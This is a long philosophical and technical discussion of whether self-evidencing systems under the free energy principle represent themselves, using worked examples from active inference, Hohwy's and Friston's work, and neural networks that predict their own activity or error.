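Adding a level might still give a system a sense of itself as an agent. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa start from a fish in a paper by Friston and others. An observer sees it hunt for food, but the fish has beliefs only about the water and its own movements. From its point of view, the water carries it towards the food. A second level with beliefs about the first could represent that the first level's states and the fish's movements vary together. They measure the sense of agency by the mutual information between these states and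 movements, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If an internal state is "left" or "right" equally often and the movement always matches it, the mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 bits if the movement matches nine times in ten, and to 0 if the two are unrelated.

In the last step of the formula's derivation, the probability of a movement depends on the sensory boundary and not on the internal state. Taken literally, this makes the movement and the internal state independent, so the measure is always 0. It works if the probability of a movement varies with the internal state, which seems to be the intention. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that the measure will track behaviour in a task where people have to work out which of several moving squares they control.

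This representation would still not be reflexive because, as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa point out, the outer particle's internal states are external to the inner particle. The inner particle could represent that those states cause the fish's movements, just as a theatregoer represents that a puppeteer moves a puppet. A sense of one's own agency would also require the inner particle to represent those states as belonging to the same system as itself, and the joint distribution has no term for that.

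The "beautiful loop" theory, which Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed in 2025, replaces the chain with a circle. A global model predicts and controls the precisions of all the levels together, and the result feeds back into what the system models. According to *Awareness of being*, the theory holds that awareness arises when a world model recursively models itself and so comes to contain knowledge of its own capacity for cognition. The theory's term for the degree of this self-modelling is "epistemic depth".

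A state can be part of a causal loop without representing itself. Suppose a global state estimates the average reliability of three layers whose reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its value should be 0.8. The system can send this number to every layer, let the layers adjust, and then compute a new average. The estimate is still correct only if it matches the average reliability of the three layers, whatever its own reliability.

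The estimate becomes reflexive if it represents the average reliability of the three layers and the estimate itself. The value 0.8 is still correct if the estimate's own reliability is 0.8, since the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.8. If its own reliability is only 0.4, the true average is 0.7, and the estimate is wrong because of its own low reliability. For a real system's estimate to represent this average and not the average of the three layers alone, something in the system must depend on the difference. For instance, a controller might use the estimate to decide how far to trust all the system's outputs, including the estimate, and might recompute or discard the estimate when it had proved unreliable.

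A feedback loop takes time to complete, which complicates this. The global state at one moment receives the effects of the global state a moment earlier, so it may be about that earlier state. Similarly, each entry in a diary may comment on the previous day's entry without commenting on itself, although the diary as a whole is partly about the diary. If the relevant vehicle is a single lasting state, the loop can give a system a state that represents itself at earlier times. But a strict same-order theory requires the conscious state to represent itself as it is now.

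*Awareness of being* proposes a computational counterpart of epistemic depth. In its model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, attention can turn towards the meta-prior, making the system aware of which cognitive mode it is in. The paper calls the connection with the beautiful loop speculative. Attention to the meta-prior is one more level in a chain unless the system also attends to that attention in the same way and adjusts its trust in that attention based on what it finds.

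## What self-evidencing says about the self

An estimate in a feedback loop represents itself only if something in the system depends on how reliable that estimate is. Even if every system that lowers its free energy gathers evidence for its own existence, a simple system need not represent itself. The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science, where it describes a kind of explanation.

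### From explanations to brains

Carl Hempel described self-evidencing explanations in 1965. An astronomer sees dark lines in a star's light and explains them by hydrogen in the star's atmosphere, which absorbs light at those wavelengths. The lines may also be her only evidence that the star contains hydrogen. Hempel did not think this made the explanation circular, because the astronomer can already see the lines and is using hydrogen only to explain why they are there.

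Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), uses an example adapted from Peter Lipton. You see a footprint in the snow outside your window, and the best explanation is a burglar. The burglar explains the print, and the print is evidence for the burglar. This circularity becomes vicious only if someone doubts the evidence, for instance by suggesting that hoaxers made the print. You cannot answer by appealing to the burglar, because the print was your reason for believing there was one. You need independent evidence, such as a missing television.

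Neither explanation is about itself. One is about a star and the other about a burglar.

Hohwy then applies this pattern to the brain. When a hypothesis from the brain's generative model explains the input, the input supports the hypothesis and, over time, the model. Hohwy treats the model as the agent, so the input becomes evidence that the agent exists. An agent can also seek such evidence, as when someone who suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for prints. Karl Friston had already reasoned that if an agent is a model of its world, anything that lowers its surprise also adds to the evidence that it exists.

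### The bound on surprise

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to its input. The model's evidence is that probability, so low surprise means high evidence. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) gives the standard relation between surprise and free energy:

free energy = surprise + distance between the belief and the exact posterior

The exact posterior is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over causes of q ln(q/p), where q is a cause's probability in the belief and p is its posterior probability. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

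Suppose either a burglar or a postman crossed the garden, with equal probability. A burglar leaves a print under the window with probability 0.9 and a postman with probability 0.1. The probability of a print is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Given a print, the exact posterior is 0.9 for the burglar and 0.1 for the postman.

| Belief (burglar, postman) | Surprise | Distance from the posterior | Free energy |
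|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

A system can calculate free energy without knowing the posterior, by comparing its belief in each cause with the cause's prior probability times its likelihood. For the even belief this gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 1.20, as in the table. With two causes, we could calculate the surprise just as easily, but in a realistic model that would mean summing over an enormous number of possible causes.

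Changing the belief cannot bring free energy below 0.69, because the print is already there. Action can reduce it further by changing the input. If a person's model gives a body temperature near 37 degrees a probability of 0.95, a temperature outside that range has a surprise of 3.0. If she is too cold, shivering can bring her back to near 37 degrees, where the surprise is 0.05.

The calculation for the garden contains an input, two possible causes, their prior probabilities, their likelihoods and a belief about them, but no term for the person at the window. Theorists often write the probability of the input as P(o | m), where m only indicates which model's probabilities to use. The system can use the model without a state that stands for m. A detective comparing the person's model with a neighbour's would have to represent both models. If the neighbour thinks that hardly anyone crosses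 gardens at night, and so gives the print a probability of only 0.1, the detective would find that the print favours the person's model by 5 to 1.

### Evidence for oneself and evidence about oneself

It is therefore worth separating two claims:

- The system gathers evidence for a model that is in fact itself.
- The system represents the evidence as being about itself.

Suppose a householder made the footprint himself while taking out the rubbish, and has forgotten. He measures it and concludes that the burglar takes size 44 shoes. He has good evidence about his own feet, but he represents it as evidence about a burglar and calls the police. If he realised that the footprint was his, he would check his boots for snow instead. The footprint is his in both cases, but he represents it as evidence about himself only in the second.

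Hohwy's *The self-evidencing agent* (2026) extends self-evidencing into a general account of mind and existence. In the opening chapter, he explains that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers primarily to the circular process by which an observation supports the model that explains it. He reserves the term "self-model" for the part of the agent's model that represents those causes of its observations that originate within the agent.

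That chapter defines self-evidencing in terms of a model of the world, whereas the abstract of *The Self-Evidencing Agent* refers, less carefully, to a model "of the world and of themselves". On the abstract's wording, a self-evidencing agent represents itself by definition. But Hohwy's general argument that self-organising systems are self-evidencing requires only a model that makes their input unsurprising, so it does not show that they all have a model of themselves.

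Hohwy's definition of a self-model also seems to need a further condition. The householder represents the maker of the print, and he is the maker, but he does not take that person to be himself. This representation is not connected to the way he controls his own behaviour, for example by making him ready to check his own boots.

### Whether a system that maintains itself must represent itself

*Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) argues that a thing's identity is a constant process of self-reconfiguration, and that this implies a self-model. If a self-model is just the model that the system embodies, the conclusion may be true, but it means only that the system gathers evidence for a model that is itself. If a self-model has to represent the system, the conclusion does not follow. A predictive coding network reconfigures itself whenever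 it changes a weight, but the rule for changing the weight uses an error, a precision and an activity, none of which represents the network.

A better argument starts from action. When a robot turns its camera, the whole image shifts, and the robot can predict the shift only if it takes the turn into account. Hohwy argues along these lines that agents need a model of themselves, because their bodies and characters are among the hidden causes of what they observe. On his view, people infer what they are like from patterns in what happens to them, much as they infer other causes, rather than knowing themselves directly.

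The experiments in *From Prediction to Self* (2026) suggest that this argument needs more than the ability to predict the effects of one's own actions. The researchers began with a very small system that could neither act nor represent itself, and added components one at a time. They measured "agency gain", the drop in prediction error when a model knows the system's action. They counted the system as representing itself only if it had a lasting internal state that improved its predictions of what it caused, and if a linear readout could recover the relevant information from that state. They found that a system could use its action in prediction without encoding it in such a state.

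Even a state that met these criteria might represent only that the camera had turned left, which is a fact about the robot's body. The case for self-representation would be stronger if the robot used the state to distinguish changes it had caused from other changes.

Free-energy theorists have noticed a similar gap. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes "strange" particles, which can be interpreted as inferring their own actions. The hunting fish was an example. A strange particle's actions do not directly influence its internal states, so it has to infer its movements from what it senses. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa report that Friston's group accepted that such a particle cannot infer that it is the agent of those movements. The group suggested that this might require beliefs about beliefs. So the particle, like the householder,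 can have a belief about something it did without representing itself as the one who did it.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) makes a similar concession about a simulation of handwriting. It calls the simulation self-evidencing, in the sense that the artefact creates its own sensory input, but says the simulation is incomplete as an account of sentient behaviour. It then turns to planning.

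### The belief "I exist"

In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy speculates that self-evidencing expresses the belief "I exist", and that the precision of this belief depends on the rate of self-evidencing. On this view, the belief becomes less precise when self-evidencing goes badly. He also speculates that some systems, perhaps including humans, may explicitly represent this precision, which could give them a more or less confident sense of being.

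One difficulty is that "I exist" is true whenever a system believes it, so if the precision measured how likely the belief was to be true, any value short of certainty would be too low. On Hohwy's account, how well the system is reducing its uncertainty varies, but this does not always match its prospects of continuing to exist. A visitor to a crowded fairground predicts her surroundings badly but is quite safe. A man reading in a quiet room that is filling with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, may predict everything well until he collapses. An estimate based on the rate of self-evidencing would be low for the visitor and high for the man, which would be correct as a measure of how well they were predicting but misleading about their survival.

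Hohwy comes close to accepting this when he writes that the belief has no content apart from the rate of uncertainty reduction. That rate is almost the same quantity that Joffily and Coricelli had used to define valence. Hohwy wants the sense of being to be more basic than emotion, so he needs to explain why one rate should produce both.

The proposal might be testable. People with Cotard's delusion may insist that they are dead or do not exist. If Hohwy is right, we might expect them to have an unusually low estimate of how well they are reducing uncertainty, though he mentions the delusion only as a possible disturbance of the first-person perspective. Finding a low estimate would support the link between prediction and the sense of being, but it would not show that the estimate had the content "I exist".

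### Is the circle vicious?

Hohwy accepts that the circle leads to scepticism. We can check a footprint against other evidence, but we cannot check all our sensory input at once, because that would mean getting outside our own brains. So we cannot rule out that a deceiving scientist is producing all of it. Hohwy regards this scepticism as a consequence of Bayesian inference rather than an objection to it. Ordinary perception can still be accurate, since the input keeps correcting the model's predictions.

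*Self-evidencing conscious experience and vicious circularity* argues that the circle does become vicious when conscious experience is the thing to be explained. Its premises are that consciousness is self-evidencing and that a self-evidencing process can neither prove that its evidence exists nor explain that evidence without presupposing it. It concludes that conscious beings cannot test whether their own experience exists or explain it in purely physical terms. The paper argues that this is why people find it so hard to believe that consciousness is an illusion.

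The second premise's claim about explanation conflicts with Hempel's account. The astronomer relies on the lines as evidence for hydrogen, but her explanation mentions only the hydrogen and how it absorbs light. Similarly, a scientist might need to be conscious to gather evidence for a theory of consciousness, even if the theory mentions only neurons. The argument may still show that nobody can test from a neutral position whether she has experiences. The paper acknowledges that researchers can avoid the circle by studying other people's reports.

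The circle also does not determine whose evidence the system is gathering. Suppose an engineer swaps the camera feeds of two robots in the same room. Robot A may explain robot B's images very well, so A's model has plenty of evidence in its favour. But if A took the images to show its own surroundings from its own position, it would be wrong, and the good fit would not reveal the mistake. A could find out by moving, because its movements would not help it predict B's images and the agency gain would be zero.

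### Why self-evidencing is not enough for consciousness

Hohwy says explicitly that self-evidencing is not sufficient for consciousness. If all self-organising systems are self-evidencing and only some are conscious, something else must distinguish the conscious ones. One could avoid this conclusion by holding that all self-organising systems are conscious, a view he calls biopsychism. He rejects it because an explanation of human consciousness would still need specific functions or structures, such as those of brains, and would then rest entirely on them.

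He looks instead for particular ways of self-evidencing that match properties of human experience. For example, he connects the unity of experience with action. He also says that even a system with all of these features could conceivably lack consciousness.

Accounts differ on how widely self-evidencing applies. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) describes minimising free energy as a physical necessity for any system that persists as distinct from its environment. Hohwy treats the principle as a method of description, so whether it applies to a system depends on how we describe that system. On either view, calling a system self-evidencing gives little reason to think it represents itself.

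### A bacterium, a thermostat and an image classifier

A bacterium such as *E. coli* keeps swimming in roughly the same direction while the concentration of a nutrient rises, and is more likely to tumble into a new direction when the concentration stops rising. If the bacterium has a model, which is disputed, the claim that it gathers evidence for itself fits quite well. Its swimming brings it the input that a living bacterium should expect, and it dies if it strays too far from suitable conditions. Hohwy holds that a very simple system with a model is self-evidencing "in exactly the same sense" as a brain.

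But the bacterium's chemical memory seems to register only that there is more nutrient now than a few seconds ago. The concentration may have risen because the bacterium moved or because nutrient drifted towards it. The bacterium keeps swimming in either case, so it does not need to represent its own contribution to the rise.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees also acts to make its input fit an expectation. If we treat its setting as a prediction with a variance of 1, a reading of 17 has an energy of ½ × 3² = 4.5, and turning on the heating reduces this towards 0. But the model that gains support is about the room, and the thermostat would keep working at 17 degrees, so it does not even gather evidence for a model that is itself. A thermostat that cooled its own circuits to stop them burning out would come closer, but its reading would still be about the temperature of a circuit.

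The predictive coding image classifier lowers its free energy by changing its activities and weights, but it never chooses its input images. Hohwy's papers suggest different answers on whether this is self-evidencing. *The self-evidencing brain* says that minimising prediction error constitutes self-evidencing, and applies the notion to perception as well as action. *Conscious self-evidencing* says that the notion makes little sense for a wholly inactive system, even one that uses predictive coding, and that there is little reason to credit such a system with a first-person perspective.

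The opening chapter of his book complicates this further by saying that self-evidencing occurs when a model exists because it is used to explain observations. An engineer might train ten classifiers, keep the one with the lowest average free energy and delete the rest. The survivor would then exist because it explained the images, although it had never acted. Hohwy also requires self-evidencing agents to manage without labelled training data, which would exclude a classifier trained on pictures labelled "coat" or "shoe", but not a version trained without labels and selected in the same way. That network would have survived because it predicted the pictures well, but its states could all be about coats and shoes.

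## Predicting one's own future and counterfactual states

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that consciousness begins with predicting what would happen if one acted. On his view, consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future", so every conscious system is also self-conscious. An image classifier that an engineer keeps for predicting pictures well never has to make such predictions.

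### Models that reach into the future

Friston claims that any system that keeps returning to the same characteristic states is self-evidencing, whether it is a virus or a person. But an action's consequences come after it, so a system can infer them only if its model covers a stretch of time. With enough of this temporal depth, the system can compare the futures that would follow from different actions and choose an action. Friston contrasts a virus, which only responds to its present surroundings, with a vegan, who can consider what she might do. He also uses temporal depth to explain why evolution is not conscious, although he regards natural selection as a kind of inference. In natural selection, the alternatives are actual organisms that compete with one another, whereas a planner simulates them internally.

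Adding levels to a model does not by itself give it temporal depth. Limanowski and Friston distinguish how far ahead a system plans from how many levels it uses in perception, and they link only planning depth to the degree of consciousness. The river filter has a higher level that changes slowly, but it takes no actions, so there are no consequences of action for it to predict.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the word "counterfactual" more broadly than Friston, who reserves it for what has not happened yet. On Seth's account, an object seems real when the brain has rich predictions about how sensations would change if the person acted differently. Someone looking at a mug expects the handle to come into view if she leans to the left, which is a prediction about the mug as it is now. Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy treat the ability to detach from the present and consider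 alternatives as the mark of cognition, not of consciousness. One could accept their proposal, and most of Friston's contrast between the virus and the vegan, without deciding which systems are conscious.

Friston supports his stronger claim with the observation that people under anaesthesia or in a coma show only reflexes, which deal with the here and now. Dreams are a difficulty for this argument, because dreamers are also unresponsive but still have experiences. Hohwy counts such detached experience among the properties that a theory of consciousness should explain. Friston could reply that dreams are simulations with some temporal depth, but then unresponsiveness doesn't reliably indicate a lack of depth. Severe pain is another difficulty, because someone in pain may plan only a few seconds ahead and still be intensely conscious.

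### Scoring a plan by risk and ambiguity

To choose between futures, an active inference agent gives each plan an expected free energy, a score that is lower for better plans:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers, measured by the same divergence used to compare a belief with the exact posterior. Ambiguity is how uncertain the outcome would still be, on average, if the agent knew the hidden state that produced it.

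Suppose a rat's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. Under plan A it predicts these same probabilities, and under plan B it predicts 0.5 for each. Neither plan involves any ambiguity.

risk of A = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

risk of B = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

If the precision of its plans is 1, the rat chooses A with a probability of 62.5 per cent and B with a probability of 37.5 per cent.

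Because the preferences are probabilities, a plan that was certain to produce food would have a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. The rat would therefore slightly prefer plan A, which fails one time in ten, whereas an agent that maximised its expected reward would prefer the certain plan. Modellers can make this effect small by setting the preferred probability of food close to 1.

Ambiguity explains why these agents explore. In plan B, the rat gets food if the left arm of a maze has the bait and none if the right arm does, so it learns from the outcome where the bait is. In plan C, a faulty dispenser drops food half the time, wherever the bait is. The chance of food is the same as in B, but the rat learns nothing about where the bait is. Plan C's ambiguity is ln 2 = 0.69 and its score is 1.20, so the rat prefers B.

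Expected free energy differs from the free energy of perception applied to later times. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simply extending the latter into the future produces an agent that does not explore. This weakens one step in Friston's argument, that systems with deep models must minimise the surprise they expect because systems that do not minimise surprise cannot exist. A system can survive without planning in this way, as the virus in his example does.

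### Predicting one's own later beliefs

An agent can also predict its own future beliefs. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) take the term "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes how many layers of beliefs about beliefs a player takes into account. Their agent predicts what it would believe after taking an action, rather than only what would happen.

Suppose a rat is in a T-maze with bait in the left or right arm, and a sign in the lower arm correctly shows which one 95 per cent of the time. The rat has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. If it enters one of them at once, it has a 50 per cent chance of food and a risk of 0.51. If it plans to read the sign first but evaluates its second move using its current belief, that move also has a risk of 0.51, so the sign seems useless for getting food. A sophisticated agent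 works out that reading the sign will leave it 95 per cent sure of one arm, whichever arm that is. If it then enters that arm, its predicted chances of food and no food are 0.95 and 0.05, and the risk is only 0.02.

In general, the score of an action is its own risk and ambiguity plus the average score of the actions that would follow, given the beliefs the agent would hold by then. This calculation branches at every possible action and observation. To keep it manageable, the simulations ignore branches with a probability below 1/16.

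In a simulated T-maze, the researchers compared a sophisticated agent that planned two moves ahead with a simpler agent that planned only one. After the first few of 32 trials, the reward was always on the left. The sophisticated agent kept visiting the sign until trial 16, while the simpler agent stopped at trial 10 and so began to exploit what it knew sooner. When the researchers made the sign's location slightly unpleasant, the simpler agent never left the centre and learned nothing, while the sophisticated agent still read the sign and switched to the left arm at trial 12.

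The two agents differed both in how far ahead they planned and in whether they predicted their beliefs. In another simulation, planning further ahead helped on its own. A rat had to reach the centre of an eight-by-eight grid and already knew which squares gave a shock. With planning horizons of one and three moves it got stuck behind a barrier, but with a horizon of four it found the shortest, eight-move path. The rat had nothing to learn about the maze, so predicting its later beliefs could not have helped.

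Even in the T-maze, a prediction that seems to be about the rat's own future belief may only be about signs and bait. "After reading 'left', I will be 95 per cent sure of the left arm" leads to the same choices as "when the sign reads 'left', the bait is on the left 95 per cent of the time". The two differ only if the rat may fail to believe what the evidence supports. Suppose it forgets the sign four times in five and then guesses. Its chance of food after visiting the sign is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 59 per cent, with a risk of 0.33. If an unpleasant sign adds 0.3 to the score, the three plans compare as follows.

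| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Enter an arm at once | 0.51 |
| Visit the sign and remember it | 0.32 |
| Visit the sign, with a four in five chance of forgetting it | 0.63 |

A rat that took its own forgetting into account would skip the sign, even though the sign is as reliable as ever. Its choice would depend on a prediction about its own belief, and no fact about the bait could replace that prediction. The agents in *Sophisticated Inference* cannot make this choice. Their equations assume they will update perfectly on whatever they observe, so the predicted belief always equals the corresponding probability about the world.

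The recursive calculation can represent a belief separately from what the evidence supports, and it does this most clearly when the belief is another agent's. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) uses the same calculation but alternates between the actions of two agents. If only one of them has read the sign, the other's belief about the bait will differ from what the sign supports, and a good plan has to allow for that.

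### Input, actions, activity and beliefs

Claims that a system "predicts itself" can refer to several different things.

| What the system predicts | Example | The prediction is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Its future input | The gauge will read 13 tomorrow | The gauge reads 13 |
| Its future action | The camera will turn left | The camera turns left |
| Its future internal state | Unit 7 will have an activity of 0.4 | The unit has that activity |
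| Its future belief | After reading the sign, the belief in "left" will be 95 per cent | The system then has that belief |

Only a prediction about a belief passes Shea's test for metarepresentation, because its correctness depends on what another state represents. The activity of unit 7 may represent something, but a prediction that this activity will be 0.4 concerns only its numerical value. None of the correctness conditions in the table specifies whose gauge, camera, unit or belief it is, so an engineer who predicted the camera's movement would be correct under the same condition as the robot.

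### Agents that have to infer what they did

Most planning agents have a record of their past actions. In animals, an efference copy (a copy of the motor command) could provide one. Some active inference models have no such record, so the agent has to infer its past actions from its observations, as it infers everything else.

Friston and colleagues' strange particles, such as the fish that takes the water to be carrying it towards food, are of this kind. The researchers say such a particle has a sense of selfhood, an "I" that follows beliefs about "my" actions. Their simulation of handwriting is evidence against this reading. An internal state became active when the simulated arm made a downward stroke. It also became active, slightly later, when the agent only saw the stroke, as if it were watching someone else write. The researchers compare this with mirror neurons. The state seems to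 represent the stroke without representing who makes it.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tests how much worse an agent performs when it doesn't know its past actions. Simulated agents had three moves to reach the left arm of a T-maze and four possible actions per move, giving 64 plans. Agents with a record of their actions could discard every plan inconsistent with their earlier moves, leaving 16 plans after one move and 4 after two. Agents without a record kept all 64 and updated each plan's probability according to how well it explained their observations. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 100 episodes. Apart from a few lapses, all the agents with a record reached the goal from episode 33 onwards. All those without one did so from episode 36, although they made somewhat more mistakes overall. So in a small maze where moves have fixed effects, an agent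 can do nearly as well by inferring its actions as by remembering them.

Unlike the fish, this agent may carry out the next step of the plan it infers, so its conclusion about what has happened directly affects what it does. But the model assumes that the inferred plan is the agent's own, and the agent cannot represent that it isn't. Suppose the agent chooses "right", and a sliding floor carries it to the left. If it considered "left" and "right" equally likely beforehand, and assumes that its moves go the intended way 90 per cent of the time and the opposite way otherwise, it will be 90 per cent sure that it chose "left". An agent with an efference copy would know what it had chosen and could suspect that the floor had moved it.

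Friston accepts in his 2018 essay that talking about self requires a generative model that distinguishes self from non-self and from other agents, and so can settle the question "did I cause that or did you?" This requirement is separate from temporal depth, since the agent on the sliding floor could plan fifty moves ahead and still be unable to make this distinction.

### Networks that predict their own activity

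Some researchers have trained ordinary neural networks to predict their internal states directly. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks extra outputs that had to match the activity of some of their own hidden units. The networks learned to lower a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × mean squared error of the self-prediction

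A network can lower its self-prediction error by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict. If a unit's activity is 0 for half the inputs and 2 for the other half, a constant prediction of 1 has a mean squared error of 1. If the network changes those activities to 0.5 and 1.5, the same prediction has an error of 0.25. Premakumar and colleagues expected networks to simplify themselves in ways like this.

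They tested networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with ten runs for each design, and measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, where more weights near zero mean a simpler network. The other was the local learning coefficient, which roughly estimates the trained network's number of effective parameters. On all three tasks, self-predicting networks were generally simpler by both measures than networks with no extra task. Giving self-prediction more weight in training usually lowered complexity further.

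Classification improved slightly on the film reviews but not on the digits or the photographs. The smallest digit networks, with 64 or 128 hidden units, largely failed to learn the digits when self-prediction was weighted most heavily. The estimates of the learning coefficient also depend on sampling settings that the researchers chose partly by eye.

It is not clear whether self-prediction in particular simplified the networks. The comparison networks had no extra task, so another task of the same size, such as predicting a different network's activity, might have had the same effect. Self-prediction was also undemanding in the digit networks, because the layer that predicted the hidden activity received that activity as input and could in principle have copied it. The networks predicted their activity in the same pass through the data, not their future activity, so their self-models had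 no temporal depth.

Premakumar and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that networks that are easier for themselves to predict should be easier for other agents to predict, which would help them cooperate.

A follow-up, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), trains a network to predict how changes to its own structure affect its function. Researchers often disable parts of a network to find out what they do, and here the results of such interventions become the network's training data. The network could not make these predictions by copying its present activity, because they concern what would happen if part of it were different. This resembles research on robots that learn models of their own bodies and use them to recover from damage.

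### A chess program and a heating controller

A chess program seems to meet much of Friston's description, although all its predictions are about positions on a board. It searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own later moves, often to a great depth, and then plays the move that leads to the best future. The search is the same whether the program is playing or analysing a game between two strangers. When it plays White in a real game, White's moves are its own because someone has connected its output to White's pieces.

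Friston could reply that planning, in his sense, includes acting to resolve uncertainty about hidden states, which a chess program never does because both players see the whole board. *Sophisticated Inference* draws a related distinction between its own recursion, which scores future beliefs, and standard methods, which score future states. But the reply does not work for a program that plays Battleships. It cannot see the enemy fleet, so a good program chooses shots partly for what they will reveal. It plans several shots ahead and predicts how each result will change its probabilities, yet it represents only ships and squares.

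Engineers also use this kind of planning in model predictive control, where a system simulates the effects of many possible sequences of actions, carries out the first step of the best one, and then plans again. Friston and colleagues note that the risk term in expected free energy can serve as the objective for such a controller. For example, a heating controller with a weather forecast may simulate the next 24 hours and turn on the boiler at four in the morning because it predicts a cold dawn. Physiologists use the term allostasis for anticipatory regulation in the body, such as the heart speeding up before a fight.

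The controller probably looks further ahead than many animals do, and it represents its own future actions as part of its plan. Like the thermostat, it does not maintain itself. A warehouse robot that plans when to recharge its battery both maintains itself and has temporal depth. Deane would not consider this enough for a sense of self, since he holds that choosing plans by their expected free energy does not produce one without a further estimate of how well the plans work.

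### The trail of sugar

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap around a tall counter. Finally Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his trolley.

Until then, like the householder with the footprint, he had evidence about himself and took it to be about someone else. He could have correctly predicted that the trail would be thicker on the next lap, which would be a consequence of his own action. But he did not represent the action as his own, so he kept walking. Learning that the culprit was the only bearded philosopher in the shop would not have been enough, because he would still have had to realise that he himself was that philosopher. Perry concluded that beliefs we express with "I" have a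 role in explaining action that no description of the person can fill.

A system can therefore predict its own state without representing it as its own. Perry's realisation changed what he did because it connected his belief about a culprit with his control over a particular sack. This suggests two conditions for a network to represent a state as its own. It would have to be able to attribute the same kind of state to itself or to something else, and the attribution would have to change how it controlled itself. The agent on the sliding floor fails the first condition, and the chess program meets the second, if at all, only through its wiring.

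*The Self-Simulational Theory of temporal extension* adds that an agent has to compare a simulation of itself as it might be with one of itself as it is, since otherwise the imagined version could not guide action. That seems right, but the comparison does not establish ownership either. A chess program compares White's present position with White's possible positions, and Perry could have compared the culprit's present route with the route the culprit ought to take. Each comparison concerns a single individual, but the system may still not represent that individual as itself.

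An engineer could test the two conditions by giving a network reports about faulty units, some in the network itself and some in an identical copy. If the report "unit 7 is stuck" was about the network's own unit, the network should stop relying on that unit. If it was about the copy, the network should continue as before and discount the copy's answers. A network that learned to do this for new faults would be treating some states as its own. The networks of Premakumar and colleagues did not use their self-predictions this way. Their classification outputs did not depend on the predictions, and the researchers removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring the networks' complexity.

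## Learned uncertainty in other artificial neural networks

The networks of Premakumar and colleagues learned to predict their own activity, not how likely their answers were to be wrong. Several other kinds of network do learn to estimate their own errors, or their designers compute an estimate for them. Most of these networks do not use predictive coding, but the estimate plays much the same role as precision and can be interpreted in the same four ways.

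### A second output for the size of the error

Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's river level from today's rainfall. Its designers can add a second output, s, and train both outputs to lower

loss = ½ × (exp(−s) × e² + s)

where e is the error of the first output. This is the energy of one layer in a predictive coding network, with s in place of ln v.

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to s is zero. The slope is ½ × (1 − exp(−s) × e²), so the best s for a given error e satisfies exp(s) = e². For an error of 3, the best s is ln 9, or about 2.20.

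| s | Variance, exp(s) | Loss for an error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.50 |
| ln 9 = 2.20 | 9 | 1.60 |
| ln 81 = 4.39 | 81 | 2.25 |

The second output, s, learns to estimate the logarithm of the squared error without being given the squared error as a target. If the network cannot tell a group of inputs apart, the best s for the group is the logarithm of their mean squared error.

An ordinary predictive coding network uses the same learned variance for every input. Here s depends on the input, so it can be low on dry days and high before storms. But s also controls how much each error changes the prediction. At s = ln 9, an error of 3 changes the prediction only a ninth as much as at s = 0, so the network may stop improving on inputs it could have learned to predict. If the network has memorised its training examples, its errors on them were unusually small, so s will be too low for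 new examples.

The number clearly has a vehicle, so it is more than a statistic. It could have the first-order content that the river varies by about 3 on days like this, or it could mean that the network's prediction is off by about 3. The training supports the second reading, because the loss contains the network's own error. But the two outputs together describe a bell curve over river levels, and the whole curve could be about the river, as the width of a belief is in the hierarchical Gaussian filter.

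### Changing the noise inside a network

The two contents differ if the network gets worse while the river stays the same. Suppose that after training, an engineer adds random noise with variance 16 to the network's first output. The mean squared error rises from 9 to 25, so the correct s is now ln 25, or 3.22. But s stays at 2.20, because neither the rainfall data nor the part of the network that computes s has changed.

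In general, one can test whether an estimate reflects the input's difficulty or the system's own state by changing the internal noise while keeping the input the same, then checking whether the estimate changes accordingly. The output s doesn't, so it reflects how hard the input usually is. It could still represent the network's errors and be wrong about them, but nothing in the trained network gives a reason to prefer that interpretation. If training continued with the noise in place, s would gradually rise to 3.22.

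The estimate also has to change in the right direction. In the tone task, the confidence of the network with fixed precision changed with the noise, but it rose as the network's accuracy fell.

### Ensembles

Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. If five networks predict river levels of 12, 13, 13, 14 and 18, the average is 14 and the variance is 4.4. The networks usually agree where the training data were plentiful and often differ where they were sparse.

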